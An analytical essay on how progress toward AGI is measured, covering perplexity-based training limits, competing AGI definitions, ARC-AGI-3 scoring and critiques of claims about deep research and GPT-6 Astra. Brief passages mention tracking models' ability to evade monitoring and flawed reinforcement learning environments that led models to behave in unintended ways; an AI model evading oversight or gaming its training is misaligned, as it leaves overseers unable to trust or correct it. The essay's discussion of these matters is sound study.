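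Pachocki wants companies to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would not exceed a limit until their methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached a specific milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's expectation that "further transformative capabilities" will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki doesn't know what those capabilities will be. Perplexity may therefore show that models are becoming more capable without showing what new things they can do, which we need to know to compare them with a definition of AGI.

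Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal measure of general capability, as reported by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

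| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Similar to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Similar to GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. The mismatch between loss and capability is especially clear for research agents. OpenAI's deep research agent, which used a version of o3, did far better on BrowseComp than GPT-4o with browsing, but perplexity would have shown almost none of that improvement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that OpenAI's figures show little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Pretraining has improved substantially since then.

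Kaplan also argues that companies could easily get around a limit on loss by changing their training in ways that raise the loss without weakening the model. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some real text a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable.

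Kaplan's remaining objection is about safety. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make a model behave in ways its developers didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.69 and 0.50, and the second model looks much better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this. The type of text may matter too.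 Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI measured its models on code. Newer models train more heavily on code.

Ivanov tested how much progress in ability perplexity misses, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The analysis predicted each model's ECI from its perplexity and release date, after adjusting for differences in tokens. Among models with the same perplexity, the ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress came without any improvement in predicting text (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar for code, web pages and other text, which suggests that OpenAI's choice of code may not matter much.

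If the same were true of the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov warns that it may not be true of them, and 19 models are a small sample. Companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning once a limit prevented them from improving pretraining, and progress would then slow by less than half.

Kaplan would keep perplexity but also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Measuring overall capability would again require an index like the ECI, and companies would have to agree on which benchmarks to include before they could agree on a limit.

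## Definitions of AGI used as yardsticks

Even if evaluators agreed on how to measure general ability, they would still need a definition of AGI to decide how much is enough. The definitions in use can lead to sharply different judgments of the same system. Suppose a research agent finds sources, reads them and writes about them better than nearly any professional, but retains nothing between tasks. If a client corrects a mistake on Monday, the agent repeats it on Tuesday. This agent would still do very well on BrowseComp and DeepResearch Bench, because every task in those tests starts afresh.

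### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Tests of paid work, such as GDPval, are the most directly relevant to this definition. Scores on research tests are relevant only to the extent that employers pay people to do similar research.

The forgetful agent's rating depends on what "most" means. Suppose a market analyst spends 60% of the week on self-contained reports and 40% on work that builds on earlier meetings. The agent outperforms the analyst at most of these tasks, but it can't take over the job unless someone briefs it every morning. So in this occupation, the agent passes if evaluators count tasks but fails if they count jobs.

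Whether OpenAI's definition includes physical work matters even more, because no research agent could meet it if jobs such as nursing and construction count. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

Their main objection is that economic value may not capture all of intelligence. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, for example, may have no clear price. They also object that a system produces economic value only when it is in use, and legal or ethical barriers could keep a capable system out of use. A defender of the economic definition can answer the second objection by testing whether a system could do the work, as GDPval does, without waiting for employers to adopt it. The first objection still holds,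 but it matters little to someone who mainly wants to know how AI will affect jobs. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra when it presented the model as the start of an "AGI era".

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI also had a five-level internal scale: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators (systems that help with invention) and organisations (systems that can do an organisation's work). The forgetful agent would reach the third level during a task. It wouldn't reach the fifth, because an organisation has to keep track of what it has promised its customers.

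AI systems have also not followed the order the scale implies. A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture looks like an innovator's work, but in the same year agents failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### Performance and generality

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, rate systems on two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. These were their examples in 2023:

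| Level | Performance | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a 1970s language program | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

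"Levels of AGI" describes "Competent AGI" as the best match for many existing definitions of AGI, but places the standard in OpenAI's Charter at "Virtuoso AGI". Two people who both say AGI is near may therefore expect systems that are two levels apart.

The forgetful agent would be an Expert or Virtuoso at the narrow task of research. To be a Competent AGI, it would have to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues also treat the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality. Raising the agent's BrowseComp score from 90% to 100% would make it better at a task it already does well, but not more general.

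Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that this scheme has only two categories of generality, narrow and general, so a system that can do three kinds of work and one that can do three hundred might both count as narrow. They propose five levels of generality instead.

The meaning of "most" is also unsettled. A system that reaches the 50th percentile on 75 of 100 cognitive tasks is a Competent AGI under a simple majority rule but not under a 90% rule. Morris and colleagues left the choice of tasks and the pass mark to a future benchmark. They expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, because people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent.

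### A profile of ten faculties

Google DeepMind's next framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), is more specific about what to test. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would give private tests of each faculty to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The result would be a profile showing what percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty, with no overall score.

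The forgetful agent might outperform 95% of people at reasoning but almost nobody at learning. Burnell and colleagues argue that a system lagging behind people in even one faculty lacks the generality of human intelligence, so excellent reports would not make up for the agent's weak learning. They also find that existing benchmarks leave large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Research tests do little to fill these gaps.

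Search tools can hide an agent's poor memory. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. But if an agent can look up a historical event, a question about the event no longer tests its memory. They suggest giving the human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the question still measures search. A question about what a client told the agent on Monday would test memory better, because the answer isn't online.

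It is also unclear how strong a profile an AGI would need. Scoring above the human median on all ten faculties is a stricter standard than it sounds, because few people would meet it. If the faculties were independent, only 1 person in 1,024 would. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is higher, but it must be below half. Burnell and colleagues do not set a pass mark and describe the framework as a starting point.

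### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the threshold for AGI at a score of 100%, which represents an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its cognitive abilities. Their categories come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that they kept ten abilities and left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

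Each ability is worth 10 points. The last column below is a hypothetical score for the forgetful agent, assuming it matches GPT-5 but can also search. Search would earn it full marks for general knowledge and for avoiding hallucinations, which is worth 4 of the 10 points for memory retrieval.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Forgetful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
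| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 62 |

Searching adds only 5 points, and even those are doubtful. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that search tools compensate for unreliable recall and hide the lack of a memory that grows with experience. GPT-5 already had full marks for reading and writing, so writing much better reports would not raise its score in those areas.

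A more capable agent could score 90% overall with full marks on nine of the ten abilities and zero on memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same example to warn that a high total can hide "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the score for each ability. A geometric mean of the ten scores would be much stricter, because a single zero would make the overall score zero.

The total therefore depends heavily on choices that the psychological theory doesn't settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists the weights, the method of combining them and the conditions for memory tests among these choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and the other half to quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. Under that formula, the forgetful agent could lose 50 points for lacking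 a body but none for its lack of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that numerical scoring requires some weights and equal weights favour breadth.

The conditions for memory tests matter because an agent allowed to save notes in a file could pass some tests, such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier that day. Burnell and colleagues would presumably give the agent credit, since they rate the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues are warier of workarounds. They argue that very long inputs, another substitute for long-term memory, fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A fair test of the notes file would check whether the agent still applies a correction after a month of other work.

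GPT-5's score is also out of date, although *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used it in November 2026. Newer models would probably score higher. The three points GPT-5 lost in reasoning were for induction and adapting to unstated rules, which are close to what ARC-AGI-3 tests.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by giving it enough training data (summarised in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If one person learns a game in ten hours and another needs a thousand to play equally well, the first is more intelligent by this definition. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any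 skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

A high research score is weak evidence by this standard, because developers train research agents on thousands of similar tasks. Even puzzles designed to resist training can have this problem. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes Google's Gemini 3 using the colour code of earlier ARC-AGI puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. ARC Prize concluded that the puzzles were well represented in the model's training data.

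For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize built new games and kept 110 of the 135 private. The private games use different mechanics from the public ones. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player has a few buttons but no instructions. The designers allowed only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and excluded words, numbers and cultural symbols. Skill at searching and reading should therefore not help.

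The score measures how many actions a player needs, including those spent working out the rules. For each level, it is

(*h* / *a*)²,

where *h* is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level and *a* is the number the AI used. A cap limits the credit for beating people, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1 to 5. Suppose an AI matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 2, needs twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and fails level 5. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 32%, although it completed four of the five levels.

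ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but an average member of the public would score lower than that. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level also leaves out everyone who failed that level.

GPT-6 Astra nearly met this standard in one of its two harnesses. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games, so the result is strong evidence of progress on the ability that Chollet considers central.

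The forgetful agent could do equally well if it reasoned well enough, because ARC-AGI-3 scores only a player's first encounter with each game. It needs to remember what it learns during a game, but not afterwards. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 by keeping notes on each game's rules in files, without training on the test games.

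Suppose a routine office task takes 50 actions to work out and 10 to carry out. A person and the forgetful agent both need 60 actions the first time, so they would get the same score. To do the task 20 times, the person needs 50 + 20 × 10, or 250 actions. The agent needs 1,200 because it has to work the task out again each time. A test that covers only the first time can't detect this difference, which would matter a great deal to an employer.

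*PotARCin* (2026) points out that "skill acquisition" in Chollet's sense means inferring a rule within a task, not learning continually over time. A defender of the test can therefore reply that it was never meant to measure continual learning. Testing only rule inference is reasonable for a benchmark, but a definition of AGI that covers any skill a person can acquire should include skills that take months of practice.

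ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI. It said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real problems. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but agrees that it is not proof, and he expects the model to struggle with open-ended tasks. Critics could call this moving the goalposts. ARC Prize answers that the series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, which changes as AI improves. Each new version can therefore show that AGI has not arrived, but not that it has.

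### Arguments against waiting for a threshold

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no threshold of capability will bring sudden, large effects. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons, whose power was obvious as soon as they exploded. The effects of AI depend on how businesses and governments adopt it, which can take decades. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give nobody a reason to act differently.

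Definitions of AGI vary widely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects examples that range from reliability comparable to a human's to outperforming the smartest people at every cognitive skill. AI could meet the first definition years before it meets the second. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revised principles put less emphasis on AGI than its Charter did.

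The argument is weaker where adoption is fast. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training finishes, so a model that could replace its researchers might have large effects within months. But this is a reason to watch for that specific ability, which a system might have without being an AGI under any of the definitions above.

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They point out that we consider people generally intelligent even though everyone makes mistakes and nobody is an expert in everything, so it is inconsistent to demand perfection or universal expertise from a machine. They also argue that a general intelligence does not have to work the way a human mind does.

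The forgetful agent could qualify as AGI by this reasoning. People with severe amnesia may be unable to form new memories, but we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence if they can still reason and hold a conversation.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made an earlier version of this claim about the models of 2023. Morris and colleagues agreed that those models were general but replied that AGI also requires performance, and that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably does not yet perform well enough. This objection is now much weaker for mathematics, where AI proves major theorems. It is still strong for paid work, as the low scores on the Remote Labor Index show.

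## Developers' claims of progress toward AGI and the replies

When OpenAI launched its deep research agent in February 2025, it described the agent as a significant step toward AGI. OpenAI had long imagined that AGI would produce novel scientific research, and it argued that a system must be able to synthesise existing knowledge, as deep research could, before it can create new knowledge.

### Synthesis as a prerequisite

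The premise holds for most research. A chemist who doesn't know what others have tried may spend months repeating it, and can't tell whether a result is new without searching the literature. But a robot that tests 10,000 compounds at random could find an antibiotic without reading anything.

But a necessary condition can be far from sufficient. Lawyers must be able to read, yet a child who has just learned to read is still far from being able to practise law. Similarly, an agent might write excellent literature reviews and never have an idea worth testing.

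Meeting a necessary condition is still some evidence, and how much depends on how doubtful it was beforehand. If AGI requires synthesis, then

P(AGI | synthesis) = P(AGI) / P(synthesis).

Suppose someone in 2024 gave language models a 20% chance of becoming AGI by 2035, and an 80% chance of learning to synthesise research by then. Once the models could synthesise research, the chance of AGI would rise to 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. If the initial chance of synthesis had been only 40%, the chance of AGI would rise to 50%. Deep research was therefore a large step toward AGI only if there had been a good chance that language models would fail to learn to synthesise research.

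The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research* (Understanding AI) that reinforcement learning had worked particularly well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. He took Deep Research as evidence that the method also worked in fields like law and architecture, and better than he had expected. In *five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, conceded that when he wrote "Deep Learning is Hitting a Wall" he had not anticipated how well such a system might work.

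This surprise suggests a stronger version of OpenAI's argument. Besides synthesising sources, research involves choosing a question, devising a method and checking the result. If the training that taught a model to synthesise sources could also teach it these other skills, deep research was early evidence that they would follow. This version depends on how far the training method generalises, which the launch announcement did not discuss.

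Later results partly support this version. By 2026, AI systems were proving major theorems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped with a well-known problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that figure to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. The *TASTE* results show that AI systems have not improved in the same way at choosing research questions. Learning to synthesise sources may not have made these proofs possible, since developers also trained models heavily on mathematics during the same period.

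The business professor Ethan Mollick drew a more modest conclusion from the same product. His article *The End of Search, The Beginning of Research*, in One Useful Thing, contrasts deep research with Operator, an OpenAI agent meant to do almost anything in a web browser. Operator repeatedly got stuck, while deep research did its one job very well. Mollick concluded that economically valuable narrow agents were already possible. If that was the main lesson, the launch showed what specialisation could achieve and was much weaker evidence of progress toward general ability.

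### Altman's estimate

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that deep research could do "a single-digit percentage of all economically valuable tasks in the world". Neither Windows Central's *Deep Research has been a personal AGI moment for me*, which reports the estimate, nor OpenAI's launch page gives a calculation to support it. The closest evidence on the launch page is the internal test on expert-level tasks, but those tasks were not a sample of the world's work, so the pass rate can't be used to estimate how much of that work deep research could do.

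Whether the estimate is right depends on what "can do" means. Suppose 40% of the value of paid work comes from work on computers, and a tenth of that, or 4% of the total, comes from gathering information and writing it up. If "can do" means producing a useful draft, and the agent does this for half of these tasks, it can do 2% of all valuable work, in line with Altman's estimate. If it means producing a report good enough to use without checking, and only a tenth of the agent's reports are, the figure is 0.4%.

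Even the top of Altman's range, 9% of economically valuable work, was far below OpenAI's Charter definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at *most* such work. An agent at 9% would need to do more than five times as much to exceed half. It would also have to do the work better than people, which Altman's estimate did not address.

The phrase "personal AGI moment" came from an OpenAI employee who said the agent did three hours of market research in ten minutes. When OpenAI released its o1 model, another employee had said the company had already achieved AGI, meaning a system better than most people at most tasks. Neither employee gave a measurement to support the claim. Altman had dismissed rumours of an imminent AGI launch as "twitter hype".

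### Errors that users can't see

Benedict Evans, in *The Deep Research problem*, tested the agent on a subject he knew well. OpenAI's product page included a sample report on smartphones, and Evans, a technology analyst, checked its figure for Japan:

| Source | iPhone share | Android share |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research's report | 69% | 31% |
| Kantar, the source behind Statista's figures | 36% | 63% |
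| Survey by a Japanese regulator | 47% | 53% |

The report cited Statista and Statcounter. Statcounter measures web traffic, so it overstates the share of phones that get more use, and its figure had not been 69% for at least a year. Statista republishes other companies' data, and its figures were nearly the reverse of those in the report. The agent had chosen poor sources and copied their figures incorrectly.

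Evans concluded that an improvement from 85% correct to 91% doesn't help him, because if he still has to check every number in a table, he might as well compile it himself. In his view, only a system that is always right would help.

Whether using an agent and checking its figures saves time depends on how long the checking takes. Suppose a table has 30 figures, each takes ten minutes to find by hand, and the agent gets 15% of them wrong. If checking a figure takes four minutes, then checking all of them and redoing the wrong ones takes 30 × 4 + 4.5 × 10, or 165 minutes, compared with 300 by hand. If checking a figure takes ten minutes, as it easily could when the original source is behind a registration page, the total is 345 minutes, 45 more than by hand.

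The requirement for perfection is also too strict. If each figure had a 99.9% chance of being right, all 30 would be right about 97% of the time, and many clients would accept that from a human analyst. Evans's criticism is stronger for the products of 2025, which fell far short of that standard. He still thought they were useful to experts, who could do two days' work in a couple of hours because they would recognise the mistakes.

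Willison (2025) pointed out that readers can catch most invented facts in an agent's report by following the references, but can't easily notice when a crucial detail is missing because it never appeared in the agent's searches.

In *Deep Research, Deep Bullshit, and the potential (model) collapse of science*, Marcus was more worried about readers who don't check at all. He predicted that nearly everything the agent wrote would look good enough to pass, that researchers would use it as a shortcut for journal articles, and that its errors would persist in the scientific literature, where future models would train on them.

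Some of the agent's admirers expected researchers to behave in much the same way. The Economist's *The danger of relying on OpenAI's Deep Research* (2025) quotes the economist Kevin Bryan, who was sure that people could get papers they "wrote" in a day into second-tier journals.

A lower error rate would not necessarily prevent this. If researchers write 1,000 papers by hand with two serious errors each, they add 2,000 errors to the literature. If an agent halves the errors per paper but makes writing so easy that researchers produce 5,000 papers, they add 5,000 errors. This argument is about harm and doesn't count against OpenAI's claim about AGI, because an agent could be a real advance in ability and still fill journals with mistakes.

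### Experts judging reports in their own fields

Lee tested the product more systematically than most early reviewers. He asked 19 readers of his newsletter for a difficult question from their field, then sent each of them an unlabeled report from OpenAI's agent and another from Google's.

Sixteen of the 19 readers preferred OpenAI's report, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the two products were equally good. Seven rated it at or near the level of an experienced professional, but with so few readers, the true share who would do so could be between about 19% and 59%. Most thought a person would need at least ten hours to produce something comparable.

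One of the seven, a retired architect, had asked for a building code checklist for a large school. The agent worked for 28 minutes and wrote 15,000 words. When it found that part of the official code was behind a paywall, it turned to documents from Arkansas, Nevada, California and a city in Washington State. The architect thought the checklist would be useful to a whole design team.

This resourcefulness is impressive, but it creates the kind of risk Evans described. Building rules differ between states, and a checklist assembled from several of them could include a requirement that doesn't apply to the project. An expert might not notice the error just by reading the checklist, as Evans had to trace the Japanese figure to its source to find out what was wrong with it. The readers' ratings are good evidence that the reports were relevant and well organised, but weaker evidence that they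 were accurate.

### Which objections have weakened

Evans argued that language models are bad at retrieving specific information. The rise in BrowseComp scores makes this objection much weaker for obscure facts with a definite answer. Models are also somewhat better calibrated than they were, at least on tests with short answers.

Copying the wrong thing from a source has been more persistent, as the *OpenBioRQ* audit of citations showed in 2026. Better models may make fewer of these errors if they have time to check their work. In November 2026, Mollick had Claude Fable 5.2 build a website about a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with other agents checking its claims against the sources. Mollick's own checks and those of other AI systems found no major errors. The problem Evans found may be smaller now, but one project is too little evidence to call it solved.

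Omissions remain hard to detect for the reason Willison gave. Benchmark scores can't confirm or refute Marcus's prediction about the literature. Testing it would require other evidence, such as a count of errors in published papers before and after researchers began to use these agents.

### What Brockman said about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a bolder claim on 3 September 2026, when its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026). His other statements were more cautious, and they didn't all make the same claim.

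Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he also expected people looking back in a couple of years to date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes his most direct statement, "I think we're there", but also reports that he said he would leave readers to decide whether Astra qualified.

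Brockman gave his personal opinion that AGI had arrived and predicted how people would later see it. OpenAI's launch page makes neither claim. Three days later, however, a summary in Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) attributed to OpenAI itself the claim that Astra had crossed the AGI threshold.

Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, notes that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". A fuzzy term can still have clear cases. "Tall" has no exact boundary, but a 2.1-metre man is tall by any reasonable standard. Astra would be a clear case of AGI if it comfortably met all the common definitions, so the strength of Brockman's claim depends on how well Astra meets each one.

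### The evidence for the claim

Brockman pointed to Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and wrote that the test was now saturated. His argument has the same problem as the argument from synthesis. Before Astra, ARC Prize had written that as long as its tests showed a gap between people and AI, "we do not have AGI". By that standard, closing the gap is necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

He put particular weight on Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does. According to Franzen, the reasoning is that every program already has an interface designed for people, so an agent that can work with a screen, mouse and keyboard can in principle use them all. Companies have otherwise had to build a special connection for each program they want an AI to use.

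This is a better argument for generality than a high score on one benchmark, because a single skill gives the agent access to many kinds of work. But an agent can operate a program without being good at the job the program is for, just as a person can learn to fill in every box of a tax program without knowing which expenses are deductible. On a version of OSWorld, a test of computer use, that gives partial credit, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75. The improvement is substantial, particularly in speed, but it doesn't look like Astra has crossed a threshold.

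OpenAI's launch page also includes a broader comparison, the Artificial Analysis index:

| Model | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 |

If Astra's general ability makes it AGI, it's hard to see from this index why GPT-5.6 Sol and three of Anthropic's models aren't AGI too. Epoch AI's index puts Astra slightly ahead of Fable 5.1, so the order depends on the choice of tests, but neither index shows Astra well ahead of every other model. Astra stands out for its results on tests of particular abilities, such as ARC-AGI-3.

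In the demonstrations, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it also searched for food and booked a tennis court. These show a wide range of abilities, but not how often Astra would fail at such tasks. Astra scored 50.0% on OpenAI's internal test of design work and 40.9% on its internal test of data science work. OpenAI gives no human score for either test, so these results can't show whether Astra outperforms people, as the Charter definition requires.

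In February 2025, OpenAI described AGI as a system that produces novel scientific research. By that definition, Astra's contribution to the prime number problem matters more than its skill with spreadsheets. OpenAI could reasonably consider both important, but a company that can choose which definition to emphasise at each launch is more likely to meet one.

### The end of the contract clause

Brockman could speak so loosely about AGI partly because the word no longer had a legal function for OpenAI. The company's agreement with Microsoft had once attached consequences to reaching AGI, which leaked documents defined as a system capable of generating up to $100 billion in profit, according to Windows Central. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but a company could earn that much from a narrow product, or build a very capable system and give it away.

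When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". While the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was in force, Microsoft would have had a financial reason to challenge a declaration and demand evidence. Now OpenAI risks little by announcing AGI, and no business partner has the same reason to dispute the claim.

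Shortly before, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast *Sources*. Siegler thinks Brockman was using it as a marketing term, and complains that the declaration distracts from the actual work. According to the briefing, earlier models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, which seems more important to him. If AI takes over more of the work of building AI, progress could speed up, whether or not anyone calls the result AGI.

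### Experts who disagreed

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, told Information Age he was sure there were "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He also said that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

Walsh is very likely right about the eight-year-old. That would rule out AGI under the stricter frameworks, which require a system to match people on every major cognitive ability, but not under the Charter's definition, because a system could outperform people at most paid work and still fail at something a child finds easy.

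Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised the definitions themselves. OpenAI has also defined AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and she asked smarter than which humans, at what, and with which tools and memory. She argued that the Charter's definition depends on what a society chooses to pay for. Care and ethical judgment may count for little under that definition.

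Johnson concluded that the public evidence doesn't show that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. This is a strong objection to announcing an "AGI era", but it applies equally to saying flatly that Astra is *not* AGI. Someone who accepts this objection can still ask narrower questions with clearer answers, such as what share of freelance projects Astra can complete.

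Marcus argued that the first reviews of Astra were likely to be too favourable because enthusiasts had received access before the launch and sceptics had not. He also asked whether Astra could make progress on any of ten tasks from a bet he had made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of them. A list like this is a useful check because nobody can adjust it to suit a new model's strengths or weaknesses.

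Not all the outside reactions were sceptical. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra.

### "Jagged AGI"

Two months later, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considered whether Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, was an AGI. He defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work a person can do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs as a whole. He concluded that the model is "almost" AGI, which he calls "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

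Mollick gave the model several open-ended challenges. On its first try, it turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console with six games, without public instructions to follow. When he asked for a business that would make at least $20,000 a year, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments, and designed a service to tell equipment sellers about upcoming public projects. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the plan if a team of MBA students had produced it. He stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business.

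The Auden website shows what Mollick means by "jagged." The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also interpreted poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself.

Epoch AI was less impressed by the same model, which did not meet its standard for employees. The two results are compatible because the conditions differed. Many different business plans could have satisfied Mollick, and he gave the model feedback on the website, while Epoch AI wanted work that met its specific standards on the first attempt. A model with good skills and uneven judgment would do better under Mollick's conditions.

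"Jagged AGI" describes such a model well, but it is a poor measure of progress. Mollick had already used the term in April 2025 for o3 and Gemini 2.5, which were superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others (quoted in Willison, 2025). By November 2026, Mollick thought the gaps were no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. The weaknesses had changed a great deal under the same label, so his descriptions of them are more informative than the label.

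### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe progress

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published ways to describe similar progress without having to announce AGI. Anthropic estimates how much AI speeds up its own research. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed ways to rate AI systems by their level of performance or by a profile of their cognitive faculties.

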